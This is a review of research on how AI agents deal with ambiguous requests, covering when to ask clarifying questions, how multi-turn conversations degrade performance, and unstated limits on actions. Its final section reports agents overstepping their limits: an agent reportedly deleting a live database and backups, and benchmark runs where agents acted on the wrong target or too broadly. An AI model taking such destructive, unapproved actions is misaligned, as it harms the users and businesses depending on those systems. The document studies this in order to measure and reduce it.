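Asking later also reduces the gain. Suppose the agent asks after it has written the calendar report, and the extra work of converting it to fiscal quarters would lower its value by 30. The manager then has a 60% chance of getting a report worth 100 and a 40% chance of getting one worth 70, for an average of 88. Asking late gains 28, compared with 40 for asking at the start.

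*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models carry out this calculation. The model lists possible intents and gives each a probability, predicts the likely answers to a question, and estimates how much each answer would improve its choice. It then subtracts a penalty for asking and picks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts if no question is worth the penalty. The tests covered guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In one game, correctly naming an animal earned 1 point and correctly diagnosing a disease earned 10, so there was more reason to ask further questions before a diagnosis.

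The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold that the researchers had tuned for each task and question penalty. However, the researchers also supplied the value of a correct choice and the penalty for each question, which managers don't state in their requests. The method also depends on the model's probabilities. If a model assigns a 1% chance to a manager meaning fiscal quarters, it will calculate that asking is worth almost nothing, even if 40% of managers mean them.

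Looking only one question ahead can also cause an agent to stop asking too soon. Suppose a report has two unsettled details, each with two equally likely values, and is worth 100 only if both are right. A guess is worth 25 on average, one answer raises that to 50, and two answers raise it to 100. If each question subtracts 30 from the total, the first seems not worth asking because its answer adds only 25, but asking both would add 75 and subtract 60.

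An agent can be unsure what the user wants or how to do the task, and asking the user mostly helps with the first. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, separate the two when choosing questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does so with a prompt that tells the agent to score its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its next action. The agent must ask if its uncertainty about the request is above a threshold. It should give a score of 0.5 if it would be "guessing on their behalf" about something the user probably cares about. In the earlier example of the 40,000 transactions, the agent might have little confidence in its work but no reason to ask the manager anything.

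### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards the person's goal. Both receive the same reward, which depends on how well the result serves the person, but only the person knows the goal at the start. Learning about the goal raises the machine's expected reward, so the machine has a reason to ask.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted this model to agents that communicate in ordinary language. Their version includes the burden on the user of reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong result. It also lets the user correct the agent, so the agent can compare asking first with acting and being corrected afterwards. Correcting a chart colour might be less trouble than answering a question about it, but a correction might come too late for a report that goes straight to the bank.

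The main practical difficulty is computing the best strategy, which depends on everything the person might want and on how each action would affect what the machine learns. Finding it exactly is infeasible in general, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a special class of games that a machine can solve exactly. In these games, when two actions would serve the task equally well, the person chooses the one that reveals the goal, and the machine interprets the choice accordingly. They tested the idea on a simple block-building task, which is much more constrained than office work.

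An assistance game also needs a model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that the models in earlier work can differ significantly from real behaviour, and *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) warns that assistance games may assume people act more optimally than they do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that users answer the questions they are asked, but a busy manager may ignore them.

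The most serious limitation of assistance games for ambiguous work is probably the assumption that the person knows the goal. Taylor's library users often couldn't state what they needed, and some preferences form only when a person sees a draft. Assistance games explain well why an agent should ask which quarter the manager means, but they offer less guidance on what it should do when the manager hasn't decided what the report should argue.

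### Questions that people can answer

A clarifying question is worth asking only if the answer matters to the result and the user can supply it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to write questions that meet both conditions. They used software issues from SWE-bench Verified, rewritten to leave out information such as error messages, steps to reproduce a fault or the behaviour the user expected.

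To find out which information mattered most, the researchers ran a coding agent on 700 rewritten issues and estimated how strongly each kind of information was associated with success. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure had the strongest association, followed by details of how to implement the fix, though this order is tentative because the margins of error overlapped. The researchers also argue that the most commonly missing details are not the most important ones, but their text and table are inconsistent about which kind is missing most often.

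They then compared questions whose answers were in the full issue with questions whose answers weren't. The answerable ones tended to be about something the user could see, look up or do. A user can share an error report, say which version of Python is installed, or run a command and copy the output. The same user probably can't describe the program's "middleware execution order", even if that would help the agent.

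CLARITI's training rewarded questions that were specific to the issue, answerable from its full version, about important information, and not already answered in the request. In the test, it asked a simulated user all its questions before a separate agent started on the code. The table shows the results for 250 issues.

| Source of the questions | Issues resolved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
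| None | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the full issue supplied | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI succeeded on three more issues than GPT-5, so the two were effectively equal, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the success lost when information was removed. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which few users would know. On another issue, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none.

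Even so, only about 37% of the questions from either model asked for something that the full issue contained and the short one didn't. When the researchers removed the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. Their other results make this doubtful, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano resolved 29.6% of issues with about the same share. Something else about the questions probably changed too.

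Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded questions for what their answers revealed. Their tasks came from a benchmark of customer service for a shop and an airline, where a small model watched an agent's tool calls and could question the customer after each one. The reward was:

reward = log-probability of the true goal after the answer − log-probability of the true goal before it

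The researchers used the small model's own probabilities, averaging their logarithms over the tokens in a written statement of the goal. A question received a positive reward if its answer made the true goal seem more likely, and asking nothing brought zero reward. The simulated customer gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions, so the model could get little reward from asking "Can you tell me more?".

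Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and achieved 23.0%. In a separate comparison, the researchers rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good. This worked as well as their own method on the shop tasks, but success on the airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, so questions that look sensible evidently don't always help.

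Clarification could not have raised success much further for at least one of these agents. Qwen3 8B succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague requests, 17.8% with the trained questioner and 18% when given the customer's full intent at the start, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information. Information gain also differs from value of information because it counts any detail of the goal, even one that wouldn't change what the agent should do.

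### When in the work to ask

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer loses its value. In 84 of LHAW's shortened tasks, they gave agents the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the full task normally required. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results depended on when the information arrived and not on whether the agent noticed it was missing. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on the two benchmarks with the clearest results.

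| Benchmark and missing information | Full request | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas: inputs | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: inputs | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
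| SWE-Bench Pro: constraints | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. This makes sense because an agent with the wrong goal chooses the wrong tools and data from its first few actions. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves.

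Gulati and colleagues also conclude that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than no answer. Their results for SWE-Bench Pro contradict this, since answers about goals, inputs and constraints all helped even 90% of the way through. Code may be easier to revise, and some of these tasks normally took only one action, so even a "late" answer to those came at the first step. The MCP-Atlas figures for goals come from only 18 combinations of task and model. Asking early is sensible, but these results don't justify withholding a question because the work is half done.

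In a separate test, agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. One of GPT-5.2's questions, whether to use "the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1", was specific enough to answer in a word, but an agent 43% of the way through a session could already have built most of the wrong table.

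An agent can't always ask its questions at the start, because it may discover a gap only after opening the files. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about far more of the gaps when Trinh and colleagues gave it access to the databases than when it saw only the requests. A reasonable compromise is to settle the purpose and the output before starting, look through the available material, and then ask about anything important that is still unclear before doing work that depends on a guess.

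*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), the coding experiment mentioned earlier, compared a single agent that could ask questions with a setup in which one agent looked for gaps while another did the work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate was 61.2% for the single agent and 69.4% for the two-agent setup. One explanation is that an agent busy editing code tends to carry on, while a separate agent only has to notice what is missing. But the second agent also added computation and another view of the problem, which might have helped on their own.

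According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), Vaughan's summary of the experiment, the two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, averaging three on each. It asked most of them early or midway through the work, whereas 44% of the single agent's questions came late. The two-agent system resolved 77% of the tasks on which it asked nothing, so it seems to have skipped questions mainly on easier tasks. With Kimi K2.6, an open model, the same arrangement also resolved 69.4% of tasks overall but asked almost nine questions per task.

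These results may not carry over to other tests. *CONTRA* tested the method from *Ask or Assume?* on a newer coding benchmark, with a limit of five questions, and found that it often failed to ask necessary ones. *CONTRA*'s own method did better with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary questions.

### Too many questions

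Pu and colleagues tested whether agents ask less when a user's time is more valuable. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and, for each description, ran it 300 times on the shortened MCP-Atlas tasks. Without asking questions, it met an average of 39.3% of each task's requirements.

| Description of the user | Questions asked in 300 runs | Gain in requirements met |
|---|---|---|
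| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No added description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent responded sensibly, and its extra questions brought diminishing returns. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question, while going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per question. Whether those last 80 questions were worthwhile depends on how much harm an interruption does, which Pu and colleagues say they did not measure. They note that interruptions can break the user's concentration, delay the work while the agent waits, and reduce trust if the agent asks too much. The agent was also told in its instructions that information might be missing, so it probably asked more than it would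 in ordinary use.

A language model then checked the five models' questions for faults and judged that GPT-5.2 had asked too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Asking too little was also common, at 21% to 31% of such runs. An agent can make both mistakes at once by asking about the file format and the font but not about the quarter. *ClarEval* gives the example of a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the items' structure and how to handle their ID numbers, and took three turns to reach the sorting order.

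The most common fault in agents' questions in LHAW was poor wording, mainly because agents combined several questions in one message. The judge found poor wording in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked questions and 45% of those in which Gemini 3 Flash did. In the PDF example, GPT-5 nano asked in a single question for the exact build process, the commands, any custom scripts and the order in which the files were produced. Combined questions like this can burden users, who might well answer one part and forget the rest.

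Three short questions in one message can be less trouble than three interruptions, especially for a manager who reads messages once an hour. Clark and Brennan's observation that taking turns requires more effort by email supports this. It seems best to number the questions, keep each one short, and hold back any that depend on the answer to another.

### Alternatives to a question

An agent can often do better than either asking or guessing silently. The table uses the quarterly report example again, in which a correct report is worth 100 and asking subtracts 8. The added assumptions are that correcting a finished report subtracts 30, that a report showing both periods is worth 80 to either manager, and that searching the files subtracts 1 and has a 70% chance of settling the question.

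| What the agent does | Average worth if the chances are 60/40 | Average worth if the chances are 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 60 | 95 |
| Asks first | 92 | 92 |
| Guesses and states the assumption, which the manager always notices | 88 | 98.5 |
| Guesses and states the assumption, which the manager notices half the time | 74 | 96.8 |
| Shows both periods | 80 | 80 |
| Searches the files, and asks only if they don't settle it | 96.6 | 96.6 |

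The figures are invented, but they show that the best choice depends on how sure the agent is. Stating the assumption is better than asking when the agent is fairly sure, because most managers will have nothing to correct, but corrections become too frequent when it is unsure. A stated assumption is also useful only if the manager reads it and can still act on it. "This report covers January to March" is hard to miss in the first line but easy to overlook in a list of 20 assumptions on the last page. If the agent has already sent the report to the bank, the correction could cost far more than 30.

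Looking for the answer first is usually best if the search is quick and the result is reliable. Last year's report or the company's accounts may show when the fiscal year starts. Pu and colleagues treated it as a fault when an agent asked for something it could have found by exploring. But the files won't always contain the answer. For example, a folder of calendar-quarter reports for the sales team doesn't show what the bank wants.

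A draft is more useful than a clarifying question that the manager can't yet answer. *SWE-INTERACT*, a coding benchmark by Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, tests this way of working. A simulated user starts with vague or incomplete instructions, inspects the agent's work and reveals requirements through feedback. Starting with a draft suits work that is easy to change. For a house or a large database, an outline or a small sample would serve the same purpose with much less work than a finished version.

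### Simulated users and real people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, who are more patient and better informed than most real ones. CLARITI's simulated user had the full issue to consult, and LHAW's had the complete original request and a list of exactly what was missing. Both simulated users replied at once and never gave up on the agent, however many questions it asked. A real manager might reply the next morning, answer only the first question or write "whatever you think is best". Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give noisy or incomplete answers. Asking therefore probably helps less with real users, and the best number of questions is probably lower.

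Simulated users also know less than real people about anything outside the original request. If an agent asked LHAW's simulated user for the report's purpose, and the request didn't include it, the user would say that they weren't sure or couldn't remember. CLARITI's training would treat the same question as unanswerable and reward it less. Yet a manager could probably answer it in a sentence, and Taylor's librarians considered it critical. Agents trained only with such users could learn to ask for file names and version numbers, and to avoid asking why the person wants the work done.

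## How intentions are lost over a conversation

A manager who asks for a quarterly report may add over the next few messages that it should cover fiscal quarters, is for the bank, and must leave out salaries. The model has to keep the earlier requirements, reinterpret the request after each new one, and discard any work based on a wrong guess. If it has already drafted a report on January to March and the fiscal quarter covers different months, nearly every figure will change, and starting again may be safer than editing the draft.

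In the earlier notation, the model should choose its final output using p(θ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the probability of each intent given all n messages. The output should therefore be similar whether the manager sends the same facts in one message or in five, but language models have responded very differently in the two cases.

### Splitting a complete instruction

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took instructions that models could already follow and split them into pieces. In one school maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%, and the model has to work out his profit. In the split version, the user first asks for Josh's profit, then gives the price, the repair cost and the increase in value in separate messages.

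A simulated user held the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing the piece that best fitted the model's last reply, so a sensible question would normally get the answer. The model had no notice that information was missing. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, and the model received the score of its best attempt. This rule favoured the split instructions, because a model given the complete instruction had only one attempt.

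The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task and ten runs of each. The table averages the models' scores out of 100, though the summary task's documents were too long for two models' context.

| Task | Complete instruction | All the pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
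| Calls to software services | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Summaries of documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Scores were on average 39% lower when the pieces arrived one at a time. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones, with GPT-4.1 and the small Llama 3.1 8B both losing 38%. Reasoning at length before answering didn't help, as o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Rewording explains little of the loss, because models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came in one message.

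In a separate test on 31 of the more complex instructions, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with only two. But long exchanges don't always hurt performance. GPT-4o did no worse when it translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because a new sentence seldom changes the translation of the earlier ones.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

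Laban and colleagues divided the fall into two parts, using the ten runs of each instruction:

ability = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Splitting the instructions reduced ability by about 16% and more than doubled unreliability, to around 50 points. The paper concludes that models mostly lose reliability. A model can still do the task on a good run, but good runs are much less likely.

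This conclusion depends partly on the measure. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, two successes in ten runs are enough for an ability score of 100. If a model's successes on an instruction fall from ten to two, its ability score stays at 100 and its unreliability score rises from 0 to 100. The manager usually has only one conversation, so the average score is a better guide to what they will get.

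Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, did not solve the problem. With temperature at zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, unreliability was 3 points for complete instructions but still 30 for instructions split across the conversation. Small differences in an early reply can change how the rest of the conversation goes.

### How early answers do lasting damage

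Laban and colleagues searched the conversations for causes and found four patterns:

- **Answering too soon.** On the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average. Those in which it waited until the final fifth scored 64.4.
- **Building on old answers.** Models' solutions grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions, which suggests that leftovers from earlier guesses remained in them.
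- **Neglecting the middle.** When documents arrived over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the final summary were to documents from the last turn, and only 8% each to those from the second and third.
- **Writing too much.** On five of the six tasks, models did worse in the conversations where their replies were longest. Long replies probably contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with the user's requirements.

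These are associations, and the comparison of early and late answers may exaggerate the effect. A correct answer ended the conversation, so a successful first attempt could count as late because no other attempt followed it.

An experiment with reminders gives better evidence that old answers lower a model's performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user split the instructions across messages. It scored 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, and 76.6 when the user instead added a final message that listed every piece and told the model its previous answers were wrong. When the user gave the same list at the start of a new conversation, it scored 90.9. The model had all the information in the last two cases, so the 14-point gap between them probably comes from what was already in the conversation.

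A user whose conversation has gone wrong should therefore ask the model to collect the requirements into one message, then check that message and start a new conversation with it. Warning the model in advance is much less effective. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask about them raised its average score by only about one point.

### Whether newer models lose less

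The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python task.

The improvement may be smaller than those two figures suggest. According to The Decoder, the new test compared split instructions with all the pieces in one message, whereas the earlier 39% loss was relative to the instruction as originally written. The older models' loss would have been roughly 36% if measured against the pieces in one message.

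Other results from early 2026 also show a large gap, only slightly narrower than before. Wizwand's *Multi-turn conversation performance on Average*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists DeepSeek-V3.2 at 94.7 with full instructions and 60.8 with instructions split across turns, a loss of 36%. The gap may be quite different for the much more capable models of late 2026.

Not everyone agrees that better models will be enough. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that scaling models up can't close it. It proposes adding a second model, a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as explicit instructions before the main model answers. With such a mediator, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 81.9 in Wizwand's list, a large gain. But the mediator works from guidelines drawn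 from past conversations, and the paper acknowledges that the users in current benchmarks behave rather uniformly, so some of what the mediator learned may be the habits of simulated users.

### Finished instructions and unfinished intentions

Splitting an instruction across several messages imitates a user who already knows what they want, not one who is still deciding. The intent θ is complete before the first message, the first message always states the overall aim, later messages never contradict earlier ones, and the user has said everything by the end. A real manager might ask for a cash-flow forecast after seeing a draft, or decide that the report is for the board instead of the bank, which would cancel some earlier requirements.

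Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test of models, not a simulation of how users behave. They still think it probably understates how often models get lost, because real users also misunderstand terms, give up, or want something impossible. This is plausible, but the experiment may also overstate the problem. The simulated user rarely corrected a wrong answer and mostly just supplied the next piece of the request. A manager who received a report on the wrong months would probably say so immediately, which would help the model more than an unrelated detail about formatting. The experiment also covered only tasks with answers that a program or another model can score, not open-ended writing.

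*UserBench* (2025) comes a little closer to ordinary conversation. Its simulated traveller begins with the basic facts of a trip and reveals a preference only when the agent asks about a relevant aspect, or after several turns without progress. The traveller also expresses preferences indirectly, so someone who wants a direct flight might say that they always seem to miss connections. The agent has to draw out and interpret the preferences instead of waiting to be told them. But these preferences are fixed from the start, so *UserBench* doesn't test how well agents help someone form an intent.

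### Faulty requests and reluctant users

Conversation can also repair a request that was faulty from the start. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced four kinds of fault into tasks that models could normally complete: an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or altered detail, and ambiguous wording. Seven models attempted the faulty tasks with and without the chance to ask a simulated user for clarification.

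On tasks involving operating systems and databases, the faults reduced success by 41% to 50% on average when the agent couldn't ask for clarification. Clarification helped every model with every kind of fault. When details were missing or altered, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 46% to 69%. Successful runs took only about one more round than they did with the original requests.

Being able to ask for clarification lowered agents' success rate on tasks that used online services, by about 25 percentage points when the wording was ambiguous. Ambiguity had reduced success relatively little on these tasks, so there was less to recover. Bao and colleagues found that some agents stopped formatting their tool calls correctly once they could also write to the user. Others mistook a technical error for a problem with the request and gave up. Both faults look more like poor tool handling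 than evidence against asking for clarification.

Each simulated user had one of five personalities, and the agents did worst with the "avoidant" user, who was reluctant to give details. Average success was 57% with this user, 67% with the "rational" user, who was precise and logical, and 70% with the "intuitive" user, who answered vaguely and by feel. Agents can apparently handle imprecise answers better than reluctance to answer.

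When a request contained a false assumption or a faulty detail, agents took a high-risk action without first getting clarification in about 70% of the tasks where such actions were possible. Some of these cases may be excusable, because an agent can't tell that somebody has replaced one plausible value with another.

### Training for the whole conversation

Several teams have tried to train models to handle conversations better. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, judged each reply by where it was likely to lead. For every candidate reply, a simulated user continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reward was:

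reward for a reply = average over the simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement score)

In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model first asked which options the user wanted. A judge that scored only the immediate reply rated the finished function higher, but the reward based on the whole conversation was higher for the question because it led to correct code.

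Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the untrained model, and with the same model told to ask questions.

| Measure, with simulated users | Untrained | Told to ask | Trained on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the intended one | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Difficult maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

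The improvement over the better alternative averages 18.5% in relative terms, but it is only two to four percentage points on the coding and maths problems. The model was too weak to solve most of those problems, whatever the user told it.

A study with 201 people is more informative about real conversations. Participants started with a rough idea for a blog post, story or personal statement and developed it with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained one. They also spent 15.6% less time than those who used the model told to ask questions, which one participant criticised for repeating itself. Good questions can therefore save time overall, at least on writing tasks. However, participants rated their own documents, and nobody checked whether a reader would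 have preferred them. One participant also complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given, so it did not always keep track of earlier requirements.

Later methods address that problem more directly. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running memory of what the user had said instead of rereading the growing conversation. The training used only school maths problems split into pieces, but accuracy also improved on harder maths and on questions about long documents. The trained models did better than ordinary ones even when they could see the full conversation.

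*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a model on instructions that arrived in pieces. The model learned to hold back until it had all the pieces, then to imitate its own answers to the complete instructions. The paper calls the loss from underspecification "largely closeable", which is encouraging because it suggests that models already have the necessary skill. But the evidence comes from the same kind of split instructions, where holding back works well because the missing pieces always arrive. Holding back would leave a manager waiting if they had nothing more to add or needed to see a draft before deciding.

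### Professionals working with agents

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested real collaboration on professional work by pairing each of 93 freelancers with one of five AI agents at a time. The freelancers had an average of 9.6 years' experience in their occupations and completed 386 sessions on 165 tasks, mostly from GDPval and the APEX benchmarks. Two AI agents, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, scored the results out of 100 against a rubric that Gemini CLI had written.

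Human participation did not clearly improve the average result. The sessions averaged 78.6, while three of the agents working alone on the same tasks averaged between 77.2 and 79.4. The comparison is rough because the sessions included two more agents and the solo agents had carefully written general instructions.

Workers varied widely around this average. The quarter with the highest estimated skill beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, and the lowest quarter in 27%. Part of this difference is circular, because Shao and colleagues estimated skill from the scores of the same sessions. But workers who were more familiar with language models before the study tended to have higher estimated skill, which suggests that some of the difference is real.

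Shao and colleagues had a language model check the conversation logs for 11 helpful behaviours, though they did not count misunderstandings. Six behaviours were associated with higher scores, and all six involve telling the agent what to do or what a good result looks like. Sessions in which the worker said who the output was for averaged 84.7, compared with 68.1 for the rest. Giving examples of good work and stating a clear goal were also associated with higher scores. The behaviours closest to repair were pointing out missing context, challenging weak reasoning, checking facts and refining the output, and none was significantly associated with scores.

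Repair may still be useful. People probably correct an agent most when the work is going badly, which would hide any benefit. The workers also had little to repair, because the tasks came with full written prompts and the workers had not chosen the goals. A freelancer could contribute professional knowledge but didn't know what the original client wanted beyond what was in the prompt. The manager who asked for the quarterly report does know what they wanted, so their corrections might help more.

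The time required is also uncertain. Workers sent about four messages per session, and the number of messages had no significant relationship with the score, but Shao and colleagues do not report how long the sessions took. A separate study by Upwork found that each round of human feedback took about 20 minutes, according to VentureBeat's *Upwork study shows AI agents excel with human partners*. At that rate, the three follow-up messages in a typical session would take an hour, though many were surely quicker. Upwork, which earns its money from freelance work, says the feedback still takes far less time than a person would need to do the job alone.

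Supervising an agent takes more effort than just writing messages. *Kolab* (2026), a collection of screen recordings of professionals working with agents on long problems, found lower satisfaction when the person and the agent did more of their work at the same time, possibly because it is hard to keep two lines of work consistent. A manager who edits the commentary while an agent rebuilds the tables may have to rewrite the commentary when the figures change.

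## Unstated limits on an agent's actions and developers' rules for reading requests

A manager can usually rewrite a bad draft, but an agent that sends email, deletes files or spends money can make mistakes that nobody can undo. For example, a manager who asks an agent to "finalize" the quarterly report could want it to save a clean copy or send the report to the bank. If the agent sends the report when the manager only wanted it saved, the bank has figures that nobody approved, whereas the opposite mistake takes only a minute to fix.

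In the earlier notation, U(y, θ) must now include everything the agent changes along the way, and a wrong reading can have a large negative value. Suppose sending the report is worth 100 points if the manager wanted it sent and −2,000 if not, while asking first is worth 92 either way. An agent that is 90% sure the manager meant "send" would average 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110 by sending it. On these invented figures, it should ask unless it is more than 99.6% sure.

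Limits like "don't send this yet" often go unstated because they seem obvious. In the AM-Bench experiments, agents that were no longer told the limits still finished the work but broke at least one limit every time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from 2026 in which an agent was reportedly working for the company PocketOS on a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing changes. The user meant it to stay there, but nothing in the instruction enforced that, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting car-rental businesses that relied on the system.

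### Acting on the wrong thing

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to measure how often agents overstep in this way. It covers 69 kinds of task from operations work, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each request, varying three things:

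- **Intent** has four levels. The clearest states the action in full, and the others remove context and add hints that the system is live.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, which is how far the damage from a mistake would spread, has two levels: a contained system and a shared or live one.

The system, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions. A program compared the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task needed. Agents did not need approval for each action. The table gives percentages of all runs. In the remaining runs, agents mostly planned or rehearsed the action without carrying it out.

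| Harness and model | Correct action and nothing more | Wrong target or too broad an action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

Every configuration overstepped more often than it got the task exactly right. The agent overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The paper's abstract gives that range as a share of all runs, which overstates the rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

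Unclear targets reduced correct actions the most. When the request named the target uniquely, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest targets, 8.6% were, and 75.1% affected the wrong object. Low accuracy is unavoidable when "the old one" fits several objects, so it matters more that agents still acted in 59.5% of those runs. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues think agents can recover from loose wording if the user could be talking about only one thing.

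Even when the request named a unique target, 31.4% of actions went beyond the necessary scope. Some of those requests had unclear intent, but part of the problem may be that agents use broad commands where narrow ones would do. Actions were too broad in 14% to 38% of runs on systems such as issue trackers and build files, but in 60% to 77% of runs on live traffic and infrastructure, where one setting can affect many services.

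Agents barely considered how much harm a mistake could do. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or live ones. A sensible engineer would surely be more hesitant on a live system, though the experiment conveyed the danger only through the wording of the request.

The more cautious agents acted less often, but a similar share of their actions overstepped. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted about half as often as it could have, and DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs, yet a little over half of each agent's actions overstepped. Ji and colleagues recommend harnesses with a built-in way to ask the user, but their results only weakly support this. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it overstepped just as often and got fewer tasks right.

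The test used small or inexpensive models and counted only one action as correct in each task, so an agent could lose credit for choosing a defensible alternative. It also left out the approval steps and local knowledge that real operations teams have. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often such accidents happen at work.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent that never acts would avoid all these errors but be useless, so a fair test must also penalise needless caution. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with the first task in each pair. The second task is the same except for one change to the request, the tools or the environment that gives the agent a reason to stop. To pass the pair, the agent has to do the first task and, in the second, refuse or ask for clarification instead of acting. An agent that always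 acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act can't score above 25%.

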